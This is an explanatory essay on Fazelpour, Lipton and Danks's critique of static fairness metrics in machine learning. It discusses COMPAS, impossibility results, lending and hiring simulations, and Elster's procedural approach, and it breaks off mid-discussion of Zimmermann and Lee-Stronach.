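# Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks on algorithmic fairness and the situated dynamics of justice

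## The paper and the approach to fairness it criticises

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether decisions based on statistical predictions, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or bail, treat people fairly. In most technical work in the field, researchers test a prediction model on records of past cases and then adjust it until some measure of inequality between groups is small enough. Sina Fazelpour, Zachary Lipton and David Danks criticise this practice in *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice*, which the Canadian Journal of Philosophy published online in 2021 and in its January 2022 issue. Fazelpour and Danks work in both philosophy and data or computer science, and Lipton works in machine learning.

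Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks claim that a model that passes a fairness test on old data can, once an institution starts using it, set off changes that cancel or reverse the intended benefit. They therefore argue that moral judgement of an intervention should consider the whole course of events it belongs to. Machine learning is their case study, but they hold that the same difficulty arises for allocation procedures that involve no algorithm.

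### How a prediction comes to guide a decision

A lender has to estimate who will repay, and an employer has to estimate who will do the job well. The usual way to produce such estimates is supervised learning. A developer gathers past cases, each of which pairs a list of features, x (what the institution knew about the person), with a target, y (what then happened). The developer then fits a model, f(x), that predicts y for people whose outcomes are not yet known. The statistical theory behind this method assumes that past and future cases all come from one fixed probability distribution, p(x, y). If the population changes after the model goes into use, good results on past cases don't guarantee good results on new ones.

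Fazelpour and colleagues take the example of a university that wants to predict which first-year students will drop out. The features might include a student's major, grades, test scores and financial aid, and the target is whether the student came back for a second year. Suppose 10% leave. A model that predicts that everyone returns is right 90% of the time but identifies none of the dropouts. Developers therefore choose another performance measure that fits the university's aims, such as the share of actual dropouts that the model catches. They can then improve the model on that measure by rebalancing the training data, making missed dropouts count more heavily during training, or moving the cutoff at which a student counts as at risk.

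No performance measure can settle whether re-enrolment is the right thing to predict or what anyone should do with the prediction. A counselling office could use the predictions to find students who need help, while an admissions office could use the same predictions to turn away applicants who resemble past dropouts, and the model would score equally well in both. Developers nonetheless tend to confine their explicit discussion of values to the choice of measure, and Fazelpour and colleagues argue that research on fairness adopted this habit.

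### Fairness metrics and the recidivism dispute

A fairness metric is a number that measures how differently a model treats or errs on two groups, computed from a dataset. Let D = 1 stand for the favourable decision, Y = 1 for a person who would in fact succeed (repay the loan, say), and A for the person's group. Demographic parity is the condition that both groups receive the favourable decision at the same rate:

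P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

Equal opportunity restricts the comparison to people who would in fact succeed:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

The second condition comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They objected to demographic parity partly because it rules out even a perfectly accurate model whenever the groups' actual success rates differ, whereas such a model always satisfies equal opportunity.

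The most famous application of such metrics is a 2016 analysis by the American newsroom ProPublica of COMPAS, a score sold by Northpointe that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, the reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014, matched them with later arrest records, and treated any score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending. The table gives the results for black and white defendants; the first row can be calculated from ProPublica's published counts.

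| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a low score | 41% | 65% |
| Share with a higher score, among those who did not reoffend (false positives) | 45% | 23% |
| Share with a low score, among those who reoffended (false negatives) | 28% | 48% |
| Share who reoffended, among those with a higher score | 63% | 59% |

A low score is the favourable outcome here, so the first row shows a failure of demographic parity and the second a failure of equal opportunity. Overall accuracy on the same counts was about 64% for black defendants and 67% for white defendants, which would have given little hint of either failure. Northpointe defended its product by citing the last row, where a higher score meant roughly the same risk whatever the defendant's race, a condition known as predictive parity. ProPublica replied by contrasting the point of view of the judges who are the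 product's main customers with that of the defendants it wrongly marks as future criminals.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica's reporters had mistakenly kept reoffenders whose scores were too recent for two years of follow-up, while dropping non-reoffenders with equally recent scores. This raised the calculated overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The false positive and false negative rates barely change after the correction, so the central finding still holds, but the figures in the last row are too high.

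Could Northpointe have satisfied both standards? Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that it could not. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends (its base rate), PPV the share of higher-scored people who reoffend, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. Then:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In ProPublica's data, the base rate p was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If a score had a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 35% in both groups, the equation would give false positive rates of about 45% for black defendants and 28% for white defendants. The data error inflates both base rates, but the argument holds as long as they differ.

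Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for scores that express a probability. They asked that a score of 30% mean a 30% chance of reoffending in each group, that people who go on to reoffend have the same average score in each group, and that the same hold for people who do not. A score can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. It can come close to meeting them only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

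More recently, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) quantified the conflict in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*. They studied scores that are correct on average across the whole population. For a yes-or-no outcome, they proved that the weighted net sum of these kinds of unfairness equals the model's mean squared error multiplied by a term for how unevenly the outcome is distributed across the groups. Adjustments that leave accuracy unchanged can therefore only move unfairness from one form to another, while a more accurate model has less unfairness to distribute. Perfect parity on every metric remains unattainable, but they also cite experiments by Bell and colleagues (2023) in which tolerating small violations made several criteria achievable together.

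### From diagnosis to target

A disparity like the one in Broward County is a reason to investigate. Its source might be policing, the use of arrest as a stand-in for crime, the questionnaire, or something else, and nobody can tell which from the scores alone. Philosophers also disagree about how much a disparity proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* contrasts Brian Hedden, who holds that fairness requires one statistical condition, that scores mean the same thing in each group, with Deborah Hellman, who treats an imbalance between types of error only as a sign that something may be wrong.

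In practice, developers also use the metric as a target state that an intervention is meant to reach. The task becomes constrained optimisation, in which the developer looks for the most accurate available model whose disparity is zero or below a set limit. For example, a developer could equalise the COMPAS false positive rates by requiring a higher score before a black defendant counts as high-risk. The model would then be "fair" by that metric, but the developer would have learned nothing about why the rates differed. Many models would also meet the same target, and two with identical accuracy and identical error rates in each group can still make their mistakes about different people.

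Because the metrics conflict, some philosophers have tried to choose among them using theories of justice. Fazelpour and colleagues grant that this work gives reasons where engineers had offered intuitions, but they object that it still results in a condition for a model to satisfy on historical data. The practice continues, and *Measuring the right thing* (2025) presents Buijsman's derivation of a metric for bank lending from John Rawls's theory of justice as an example to follow.

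### Ideal theory on a small scale

Two of the three authors had already connected this objection to political philosophy, where ideal theory starts from a picture of a just world and measures the distance to it, while non-ideal theory starts from actual injustices and their causes. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) argued that the standard method in fair machine learning is ideal theory on a small scale, with a single decision-maker in place of a whole society. Researchers describe a fair state of affairs, express it as a metric, and treat any shortfall as an injustice to reduce. If the comparison holds, the method should share the known problems of ideal theory, and Fazelpour and Lipton press three of them.

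One problem is that an ideal can hide or misdescribe injustices. A judge who refuses parole to everyone, whatever the facts of the case, satisfies every demand for parity between groups but wrongs many people. Metrics also leave out history. In American higher education, the gap in representation between white and Asian students appears to favour Asian students despite past discrimination against them, while the gap between white and black students stems from discrimination. Demographic parity counts both as the same kind of violation. This second example is more damaging, because a defender of metrics can add a separate rule against arbitrary refusals, but no refinement of a parity condition will identify the cause of a gap.

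They also object to the remedies this approach can suggest, because a policy can resemble the ideal in one respect and still leave in place, or even strengthen, whatever keeps the actual society from reaching it. For example, people have argued against affirmative action on the grounds that an ideal society would ignore race, so institutions should stop taking race into account now.

The last criticism is about responsibility. Ideal theorists commonly assume strict compliance, meaning that nearly everyone does what justice requires. Under partial compliance, when only some agents do, it is unclear who has to make up for those who don't. Suppose schools serve one group badly and employers then see weaker applications from that group. A metric computed on an employer's data shows a disparity but not how much of it the employer caused or ought to correct.

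Fazelpour and Lipton read the impossibility results in the same way. They take the theorems to show that one agent cannot end every disparity at once through its own predictions, not that fairness is impossible, as some people had concluded. Of the quantities involved (features, group membership, outcomes and predictions), the decision-maker controls only the predictions, and the rest are the product of an unjust society with many decision-makers. This seems right about base rates, which no lender or court can equalise by rescoring people. It slightly understates what a single institution can do, since collecting better information can make its model more accurate, which by Elzayn and Goldin's result reduces the total unfairness it has to distribute.

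The mismatch between method and purpose matters so much partly for commercial reasons. Fazelpour and Lipton point to Pymetrics, a hiring platform that tested its system against demographic parity alone and advertised it as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias".

### Can reformers do without an ideal?

The obvious objection is that nobody can call a change an improvement without some idea of what it is an improvement towards. Rawls gave ideal theory priority for this sort of reason, holding that guidance for unjust societies depends on the principles of a just one. Fazelpour and Lipton take their reply from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. In her account, people start from a problem that gives rise to reasonable complaints, then ask what causes it and who can change it. Ideals serve as hypotheses about what would solve the problem, and people should revise them if they fail. An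 admissions office might adopt equal admission rates on the hypothesis that this will end the exclusion of some group. If members of the group then enrol but leave within a year, the office has evidence against its ideal as well as its methods.

The reply succeeds against the demand for a complete picture of a just society. The economist Amartya Sen argued that such a picture is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing real options, and the fairness metrics support both claims. One can prefer a 10-point gap in error rates to a 20-point gap without believing that a gap of zero would be just. And an ideal of parity in all respects does not rank two models that fall short of it in different respects, which is the choice developers usually face. But some standard is still needed, because somebody must decide which complaints are reasonable and what would count as solving the problem. Anderson's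 account moves that decision elsewhere but does not remove it.

Sahlgren (2024), in *When the Ideal Does Not Compute*, accepts the need for a standard and concludes that ideal and non-ideal approaches lie on a continuum. Researchers can make their work less ideal in several independent ways. They can aim to remove clear wrongs, rank the feasible models, or treat parity as a distant goal and plan permissible steps towards it. They can also drop convenient assumptions about past injustice, how users act on predictions, or whether other institutions comply. On this view, idealised models remain useful because they isolate one factor at a time, and Sahlgren faults Fazelpour and Lipton for writing as though all fairness research had the same practical purpose. This is a fair correction to the 2020 paper's generalisation, but it does little to justify a developer's applying a result from the idealised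 end of the continuum directly to hiring.

In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) raise a different challenge by denying that fairness metrics express an ideal distribution. Theories of justice usually concern what each individual should get, and no real system delivers it exactly. Group metrics test whether the resulting errors fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Their example is a teacher whose students all deserve a B, but who gives a C to those from a small minority. The grades are nearly equal when measured across individuals, and only a comparison of groups reveals the bias. On this view, metrics are tools for an imperfect world, and "ideal theory" describes them less well than Fazelpour and Lipton supposed. But Hertweck and colleagues endorse the complaint that the field leans on ideal theories, and they consider only what a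 decision system's data can show, so the charges about remedies and responsibility still stand.

Fazelpour and Lipton had also observed in 2020 that the usual evaluations are static and local. A static evaluation judges a decision rule on one snapshot of past data, as if the population would not change, and a local one judges a single decision-maker while ignoring the others it interacts with. They did not develop the point far, and their advice amounted to a call for causal knowledge of the social setting and for human judgement. Their later paper with Danks focuses on change over time. It draws on models of lending, admissions and hiring in which an intervention that looks fair on existing data can fail, or do harm, once people and institutions respond to it. It also proposes that the trajectory, the whole sequence of actions and social states, should itself be judged morally. How much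 of this a defender of fairness metrics has to accept depends first on how badly the assumption of a fixed p(x, y) fails once a model is in use.

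## Why meeting a fairness criterion today can fail tomorrow

Fazelpour and colleagues argue that this assumption fails badly enough to make fairness metrics an unreliable guide to action. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. The usual evaluations of fairness are static and local.
2. Once a decision-maker uses a model, its decisions change people's circumstances, give future applicants reasons to behave differently, and affect other institutions.
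3. Past data do not show how these changes will go. Two situations can have the same statistics and still need opposite interventions.
4. Meeting a criterion on past data therefore gives no assurance that the intervention will achieve its aim.

Decisions can change the people or data on which later decisions are based, a process called a feedback loop. For example, police who monitor high-crime neighbourhoods more heavily also record more crime there, which seems to justify still heavier monitoring. The consequences of a decision are therefore not always small. Few defenders of fairness metrics would deny that decisions have consequences, but they could reply that these are usually small, or that fair decisions today tend to produce a fairer population tomorrow. The studies behind the argument examine the second claim by imposing a fairness criterion and working out what happens next.

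### Loans that lower credit scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled a bank that serves two groups with different credit scores. A borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after a default. The average change in one group's score is:

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

The sum runs over all possible scores x. The share of the group with score x is π(x), the probability that the bank lends to someone with that score is τ(x), and the change in score that such a borrower can expect is Δ(x), where:

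Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

Here ρ(x) is the probability of repayment, c₊ is the number of points a borrower gains by repaying, and c₋ is the (negative) change after a default.

Suppose, as an invented example, that repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score and default subtracts 150. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds and lowers it if the chance is below that.

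| Part of the group | Chance of repayment | Expected change per borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Best 20% | 0.9 | +52.5 |
| Next 30% | 0.7 | +7.5 |
| Remaining 50% | 0.4 | −60 |

Lending to the best 20% of the group raises its mean score by 10.5 points, and lending to the best 50% raises it by 12.75. Lending to the best 80% lowers it by 5.25, because the extra defaults outweigh the better borrowers' gains.

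Suppose also that the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. It then needs an 80% chance of repayment to break even, so a bank interested only in profit would lend only to the best 20%. Demographic parity would help this group if it raised the lending rate to 50% and harm it if it raised the rate to 80%. The bank would satisfy the criterion in both cases.

If a default lowered the borrower's score by 25 points instead of 150, lending to the best 80% would raise the mean by 31 points. A dataset of scores and repayments could be identical in the two situations, and so could every fairness metric a developer computed from it.

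Liu and colleagues proved general versions of these results. They assumed that any loan the bank expects to profit from also raises the borrower's expected score, since a bank usually loses more from a default than it gains from repayment. Under this assumption, pure profit-seeking never lowers a group's mean score. Demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise the mean more than profit-seeking does, but each can also lower it. The risk is greater when the disadvantaged group is small, because the bank then sets its lending rates mainly to suit the larger group. Neither criterion is always safer, and equal opportunity can lead the bank to lend to fewer members of the disadvantaged group than profit-seeking would.

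They then applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, using the same gain of 75 points and loss of 150. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the mean score of black borrowers, while equal opportunity and profit-seeking did not. When a default cost the bank ten times as much, none of the three policies lowered it. The score distributions and repayment rates were real, but the bank's profits and the changes in score were assumed. The exercise therefore shows that harm is possible with a realistic population, but not that any lender has caused it.

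Fazelpour and colleagues cite this work, among other research, for the claim that an intervention can worsen even the metric it was meant to optimise. The lending model supports a weaker claim, since the bank does achieve parity and the harm is to people's credit scores. That is enough for their argument, because wider access to credit is supposed to benefit the group.

Two features of the model support those who defend fairness metrics. Liu and colleagues proved that if the bank underestimates a group's scores, and so lends to too few of its members, a criterion that raises the lending rate is more likely to help. They concluded that likely measurement error is a reason to consider such criteria. They also assumed that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged on average. If refusals themselves harm applicants, for example by closing off training or a business opportunity, the model understates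 the benefit of lending more.

### Models that cannot see gender

An intervention can also change applicants' incentives. Fazelpour and colleagues illustrate this with *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017), which examined methods that aim for equal selection rates by using gender during training but withholding it from the finished model. Such a model can equalise the rates only by relying on other features that correlate with gender.

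In a simulated hiring example, women had, on average, less work experience and longer hair than men. The method nearly equalised hiring between men and women by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience whom the employer would previously have hired, and accepted some less experienced men with long hair.

Lipton and colleagues then used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. A model trained on the altered records admitted women at 71% of the rate for men, and the gender-blind method could raise that figure only to about 78%. It also switched 43 applicants from admitted to rejected, including five women whose other features resembled those of male applicants.

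In Fazelpour and colleagues' account, the model favoured applicants to subfields with more women, such as human–computer interaction, and penalised applicants to male-dominated ones. It therefore hurt women who applied to the subfields where women were scarcest. It also gave all applicants a reason to misreport their interests. If enough of them did so, stated interests would no longer indicate gender, and the method could no longer produce parity.

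The original experiment supports only part of this. It shows directly that the method can harm some of the women it is supposed to help, although few were harmed and the bias was artificial. The researchers mentioned applicants' countries and interests as clues to gender, but did not measure the effect of particular subfields or observe how applicants responded. The point about incentives is a reasonable inference from how the method works.

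The experiment also gives little reason to reject parity itself. When Lipton and colleagues allowed a different admission threshold for each gender, they reached almost complete parity and lost less than one point of accuracy compared with the blind method. They could do so without rejecting any woman whom the original model would have admitted. The harm came from combining parity with blindness, so a developer who may lawfully use gender can avoid it.

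### When only some employers comply

An employer's own data cannot show what its rivals are doing. In *Fair Machine Learning Under Partial Compliance*, Dai, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) simulated a job market with 50 employers, some of whom adopted a form of demographic parity while the rest hired the highest scorers. In each round, 1,250 new applicants each chose one employer, and each employer hired ten people. The disadvantaged group's scores were on average 0.3 standard deviations lower. When no employer adopted parity, its members were hired at about 75% of the other group's rate.

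Compliant employers matched their hires either to the make-up of the whole applicant population (global parity) or to that of their own applicants (local parity). Applicants could adapt by shifting their applications towards whichever kind of employer had recently accepted more of their group. The table shows how far the market moved from the original gap towards equal hiring rates.

| Policy of compliant employers | Disadvantaged group is 25% of applicants | Disadvantaged group is 50% of applicants |
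|---|---|---|
| Global parity | 80% compliance brings about half the benefit | 80% compliance brings no benefit |
| Local parity | Full parity at about 30% compliance | Full parity at about 50% compliance |

This happens because applicants from the disadvantaged group move towards compliant employers, so the other employers get fewer of these applicants and hire fewer of them. A compliant employer cannot make up for this under global parity, because it always hires a fixed share from the group. Under local parity, it can fill every vacancy from the group if only group members apply. Full parity then arrives roughly when the compliant employers' share of the jobs matches the group's share of the applicants.

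Under local parity, employers that did not comply ended up with no applicants from the disadvantaged group, so the market reached equal hiring rates through segregated workplaces. This segregation matters to anyone who supports affirmative action for the sake of integration or diversity, but a parity figure for the whole market would not show it.

Applicants keep moving until their group has the same chance of acceptance at compliant and non-compliant employers. Under global parity, this could also mislead an auditor who compared only acceptance rates into concluding that the two kinds of employer were behaving alike, although the compliant ones were hiring many more disadvantaged people. Dai and colleagues compare this with a result by D'Amour and colleagues (2020), who simulated decisions over time and found that enforcing equal opportunity at every step does not necessarily produce equal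 opportunity over the whole period. That result is closer than the lending model to a criterion failing by its own standard.

How well these results generalize depends on how applicants behave. When the simulated applicants chose employers at random, progress was exactly proportional to compliance. Dai and colleagues present the model as the simplest one that captures partial compliance, and say they are not offering direct policy advice. They also cite a claim by the hiring platform Applied that fairness-conscious hiring brings in more applications from minority groups. This suggests that applicants respond in some way to how employers hire, though Applied is describing its own product.

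### How time can help

Later effects can also favour an intervention. Fazelpour and colleagues cite *A Short-Term Intervention for Long-Term Fairness in the Labor Market*, in which Hu and Chen (2018) modelled a market with a temporary and a permanent stage. Requiring demographic parity in the temporary stage led to an equitable long-run equilibrium in the permanent one, where employers no longer had to consider group membership. Looking only at the temporary stage, one would see only unequal treatment. However, in earlier economic work, Coate and Loury found that affirmative action could either eliminate negative stereotypes or appear to confirm them, depending on the parameters of their model.

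Fazelpour and colleagues also use Hu and Chen's result to argue that fairness criteria that conflict today under the impossibility theorems can become compatible later, if an intervention brings the groups' base rates together.

Research from 2026 has added to the favourable side. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, returned to the 2003 credit data and asked when a fairer policy also turns out better for the lender. They computed a range of policies, each minimising:

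(1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness

The weight λ runs from 0 (ignore fairness) to 1 (ignore the lender's loss). In their main tests, they measured unfairness as the refusal rate of the worse-off group. They applied each policy to 500,000 simulated applicants, let the scores change once, and applied the same policy again to the changed population. A default lowered an applicant's score by 150 points and a refusal lowered it by 50, while repayment raised it by 37.5, 75 or 150.

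In these three settings, every weight below about 0.09, 0.19 and 0.27 respectively was a poor choice, because some fairer policy did at least as well after deployment for both the lender and the worse-off group, and better for one of them. This happened because an applicant just below the lender's break-even point costs little to accept, and one who repays becomes a more profitable customer next time. Part of the trade-off that the lender appeared to face on the old data disappeared once the population had changed.

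The result depends on how fairness is measured. When Valdrighi and colleagues instead measured the gap between the two groups' refusal rates, which corresponds to demographic parity, the lender did best after deployment by giving fairness no weight. When it did give fairness weight, it closed the gap partly by refusing more white applicants, and it lost more from those refusals than it gained from lending to more black applicants. In another test, where scores could only fall, a lender judged by its accuracy appeared to improve as black borrowers defaulted, because it was now "correct" to refuse more of them.

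The cost of fairness may fall further over a longer period. In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Jabbari and Wang (2026) calculated how much of its profit a lender could lose if the groups' mean scores had to end up close together. Over a single round, the worst-case loss approaches 100% as the permitted gap shrinks to zero, even if the groups start out almost identical. Over many rounds, the lender can invest in people whose scores it expects to rise, including some on whom it loses money at first. In a simulation of one million people over 100 rounds, this policy narrowed the gap between the groups and earned more than the three alternatives, including one that maximised immediate profit.

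The simulation over many rounds used invented populations, and the theorems behind it need strong assumptions. In one version, the people the lender invests in must hardly ever fail. In the other, being selected must raise everyone's expected score, which rules out the borrowers who made lending harmful in the 2018 model.

In a third study, *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of target in a lending simulator where a group that faces repeated refusals gradually stops applying. A lender trained to satisfy equal opportunity met the criterion early, after which the constraint had no further effect and the lender behaved like a profit-seeker. Between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. A second lender, penalised for differences in average wealth, closed the wealth gap while keeping two-thirds of the maximum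 profit.

Palit and colleagues conclude that long-term fairness requires parity in outcomes, such as wealth, and that parity in decisions will not produce it. Their simulator favours this conclusion because defaulting does not make a borrower poorer, so generous lending cannot do the damage that Liu and colleagues described.

The three studies qualify the 2018 account more than they contradict it. They show that later effects can strengthen the case for a fairness intervention as well as weaken it, and confirm that a developer cannot tell from the original data which will happen.

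### What simple models can establish

If the answer changes with the assumptions, the models may be of little use to decision-makers. Chouldechova, one of the researchers behind the admissions study, and Aaron Roth raised this objection in 2020. They said the predictions of most such models are brittle and "do not provide robust guidance for how to navigate" long-term effects. Fazelpour and colleagues quote and agree with this assessment.

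In the invented lending example, changing one assumption reverses the ranking of the two policies. When refusals did no harm, profit-seeking raised the group's mean score by 10.5 points, while lending to the best 80% of the group lowered it by 5.25. If each refusal instead lowers a person's score by 50 points, as in the simulations by Valdrighi and colleagues, profit-seeking lowers the mean by 29.5 points because it refuses 80% of the group, while lending to the best 80% lowers it by 15.25.

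This undermines any attempt to derive a policy directly from the models. Liu and colleagues, for example, do not show that demographic parity usually harms borrowers. But a single coherent counterexample is enough to refute the claim that meeting a criterion must benefit the group, and the reversal in the example strengthens the case against static evaluation, because the original dataset contains no information about the harm a refusal does. A developer who relies on the static metric still faces this uncertainty, because they are in effect assuming that decisions change nothing, which is also a model of the future and seldom a plausible one.

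People can also use simple models to work out what to measure. In lending, the important quantities include the damage done by a default and by a refusal, and in hiring they include how readily applicants move between employers. The models cannot show how large these quantities are in a particular place, or how often fairness interventions go wrong in practice.

Only observation of working systems could settle that, and none of the studies discussed here followed a fairness intervention after an institution had adopted it. Such evidence is hard to obtain, Palit and colleagues explain, because standard credit datasets record the results of one fixed lending rule and do not follow the same people through repeated decisions. A live experiment could supply the missing data, but to measure long-term harm to a protected group, a lender would have to use rules it expects to fail. Palit and colleagues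 consider this ethically indefensible and incompatible with fair-lending regulation. However, lenders do change their rules for ordinary business reasons, and they could record what happens to applicants' scores afterwards without running such an experiment.

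## Should outcomes, procedures or models be judged instead?

Fazelpour and colleagues also reject long-term outcomes, such as equal wealth or equal access to credit in ten years' time, as a target for a lender that cannot trust a fairness metric computed on old data. These outcomes are closer to what people care about, but nobody can reliably tell in advance which policy will achieve them, and often nobody can tell afterwards whether a policy has. Other writers therefore propose judging something more immediate, such as the decision procedure or the predictive model.

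### Why a better target does not help

Much of the case against targets comes from the social theorist Jon Elster. Judging an institution by its results requires an account of which results are good and a causal theory of how institutions produce them. In *Securities Against Misrule*, Elster (2013) argues that philosophers and social scientists have proposed many of both, with no agreed way to choose among them. He guesses that the Financial Times published dozens of theories about what caused the financial crisis, all stated with great confidence. Even if everyone agreed on a fairness metric, they would still disagree about how institutions affect it.

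The dispute also makes abuse easier, because someone who already favours a policy can search for a model that supports it and then present the policy as if it followed from the model. Elster cites economists who concluded that each execution prevents up to 18 murders and that the right to carry concealed handguns saves lives. He considers their statistics little more than curve-fitting.

This argument supports caution about causal models, but not general scepticism. Elster could not dismiss those studies as bad statistics unless some causal analyses were better than others. He also mentions a safeguard, setting aside half the data until one has chosen which models to fit. However, that would not tell a lender what will happen under an untried policy.

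Fazelpour and colleagues add that lenders often cannot observe the outcomes they would need. A borrower may default decades after taking out a loan, and a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Lenders guess at the missing outcomes, a practice known as reject inference, and some of these guesses rest on strong assumptions that nobody can check. A decision can also change the predicted outcome. For example, if prison makes people more likely to reoffend, their later offences are a poor test of the prediction used to justify imprisoning them.

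Recent work has made progress on the problem of refused applicants. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, first show that a lender looking only at the people it accepted would always appear to satisfy equal opportunity, because every good borrower among them has, by definition, received a loan.

A lender can instead use a second model to predict how refused applicants would have behaved. For the difference between two groups' true repayment rates, the result is:

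estimated gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀)

Here r is the share of a group that the lender refuses, and ε is the average amount by which the second model overestimates repayment among those refused. Suppose the model overestimates by 10 percentage points in both groups, but the lender refuses 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 0. The estimate is then 6 points too high for group 1 and 2 points too high for group 0, which would hide a real 4-point gap to group 1's disadvantage.

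Valdrighi and colleagues prove that if the estimated gap and the error in brackets are each within half of a chosen limit, the true gap stays within that limit. They estimate the error by giving extra weight to accepted applicants who resemble refused ones. This works only if the lender has accepted some such people, so their algorithm encourages lending to a wider range of applicants. In partly simulated tests, the algorithm was about as fair and as profitable as one given everyone's true outcome.

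The premise about refused applicants is therefore weaker than it was in 2021, since a lender can sometimes put limits on what it doesn't know. The other premises still hold. The method assumes that the link between a person's features and their chance of repaying never changes, although a recession could easily change it. It also doesn't show which causal model is right, and the lender must still wait for borrowers to repay or default. A lender can check whether it has met demographic parity without repayment data, but without that data it may not be able to tell whether meeting it did any good.

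### Elster's case for judging procedures

Elster's own response is to stop justifying institutions by their results. In *Local Justice* (1992), as Fazelpour and colleagues recount, he described how incentives and partial compliance upset schemes for university admissions, military drafts and layoffs, and called it naive to think that designers could fine-tune a scheme to allow for all such effects. His 2013 book develops an alternative, mainly for juries, assemblies and elections. The argument runs roughly as follows:

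1. Designers cannot reliably foresee or verify the consequences of a scheme, and they disagree about which consequences are good.
2. They do know some of the things that make people decide badly, including self-interest, passion, prejudice and bias.
3. They should therefore judge a procedure by how well it removes or blocks these known obstacles.
4. Once they have done what they can, they should accept the results, or "let the chips fall where they may".

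Elster doubts that institutions can do this by picking better people. He quotes two famous American defence lawyers, one of whom preferred older jurors because they were kinder, while the other preferred younger ones because they were more tolerant. He would rather change what ordinary decision-makers know and what others know about them. A court can keep a defendant's criminal record from the jury, and a secret ballot stops a vote buyer from checking how the people he paid voted. *Institutional design for democracies* (2013), a discussion of the book, applies the idea to a hospital committee that chooses preferred medicines. The committee's members should not know how each choice would affect their incomes.

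Fazelpour and colleagues call Elster's view "impure procedural". In pure procedural justice, the procedure alone determines what is fair, so nobody can complain after a fair coin toss that the wrong side won. Elster's view is impure because it accepts that a well-designed procedure can still produce a bad result, which someone may need to overturn.

Fazelpour and colleagues see much merit in focusing on procedure, because it draws attention back to the value judgements that debates about metrics leave out, such as deciding what to predict.

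### Does the procedural view avoid judging outcomes?

Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks mainly object that Elster cannot exclude outcomes as completely as he wants to. If someone must be able to overturn bad results, someone must anticipate and evaluate results. But they concede in a footnote that this takes less detailed knowledge than designing a policy around its consequences. A regulator might notice that defaults have doubled in one district without being able to predict the effect of each possible lending rule. The objection is therefore a good reason to reject an exclusive focus on procedures, but it does not refute Elster's doubts about fine-tuning policies.

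Elster could also allow decisions to be overruled only for faults in the procedure. An appeal court can quash a verdict because someone bribed a juror, without deciding whether the defendant was guilty. He is strict about this in at least one setting, since Barber's review of the book, *Institutional Cures For Cognitive Ailments*, quotes him as saying that judges have "no business overriding" a properly elected and organised legislature. This version avoids the objection but has a serious drawback, because people harmed by a properly made decision would have no remedy.

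Fazelpour and colleagues also argue that calling something a bias presupposes a standard of good outcomes. They credit this worry to Gerlsbeck's 2014 review, *Elster's Benthamite Project*. For instance, people often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall examples. This habit is a defect only if it departs from some standard, such as rational choice theory.

The inference seems too quick for errors of this kind. A juror who overestimates a danger because of a vivid news story has a false belief, and we can say so without any view about which verdicts, or which distribution of loans, would be good. Prejudice is a harder case for Elster. Barber points out that people recognise racism as a fault partly because they hold the moral belief that members of every group deserve equal concern. The purpose of the institution matters too. A disabled legislator has a personal interest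 in laws against disability discrimination, but may also understand better than anyone why they are needed. Barber thinks Elster can leave a jury's purpose unstated only because nearly everyone agrees that juries should convict the guilty and acquit the innocent.

People agree far less about the purpose of lending, hiring and university admissions. Favouring applicants from a neglected district could be a prejudice if a scheme aims at profit, or the whole point if it aims at wider access. The reply refutes Elster's claim to be neutral about ends, but not his more modest advice. Bribery and falsified records would spoil decisions under any plausible aim, so designers can remove them without first agreeing on one.

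Even that advice requires some causal knowledge. Elster himself says that moving officials between posts protects them from corruption but can leave them less competent, so it is hard to know when to move them. Hiding information is also risky when a model makes the decision. For example, the gender-blind hiring model in the previous section favoured long hair.

### Treating like cases alike

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2022) defend a more demanding idea of procedural justice in *Proceed with Caution*, published in the same journal issue as Fazelpour and colleagues' paper. They start from the principle that a just procedure treats like cases alike. They then imagine a mortgage company whose algorithm predicts defaults accurately. One applicant is a single mother with gaps in her employment because she lacked affordable childcare. Two others are a couple from a historically redlined district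 (one that lenders avoided on racial grounds) with underfunded schools. A fourth applicant poses the same credit risk but has suffered no comparable disadvantage.

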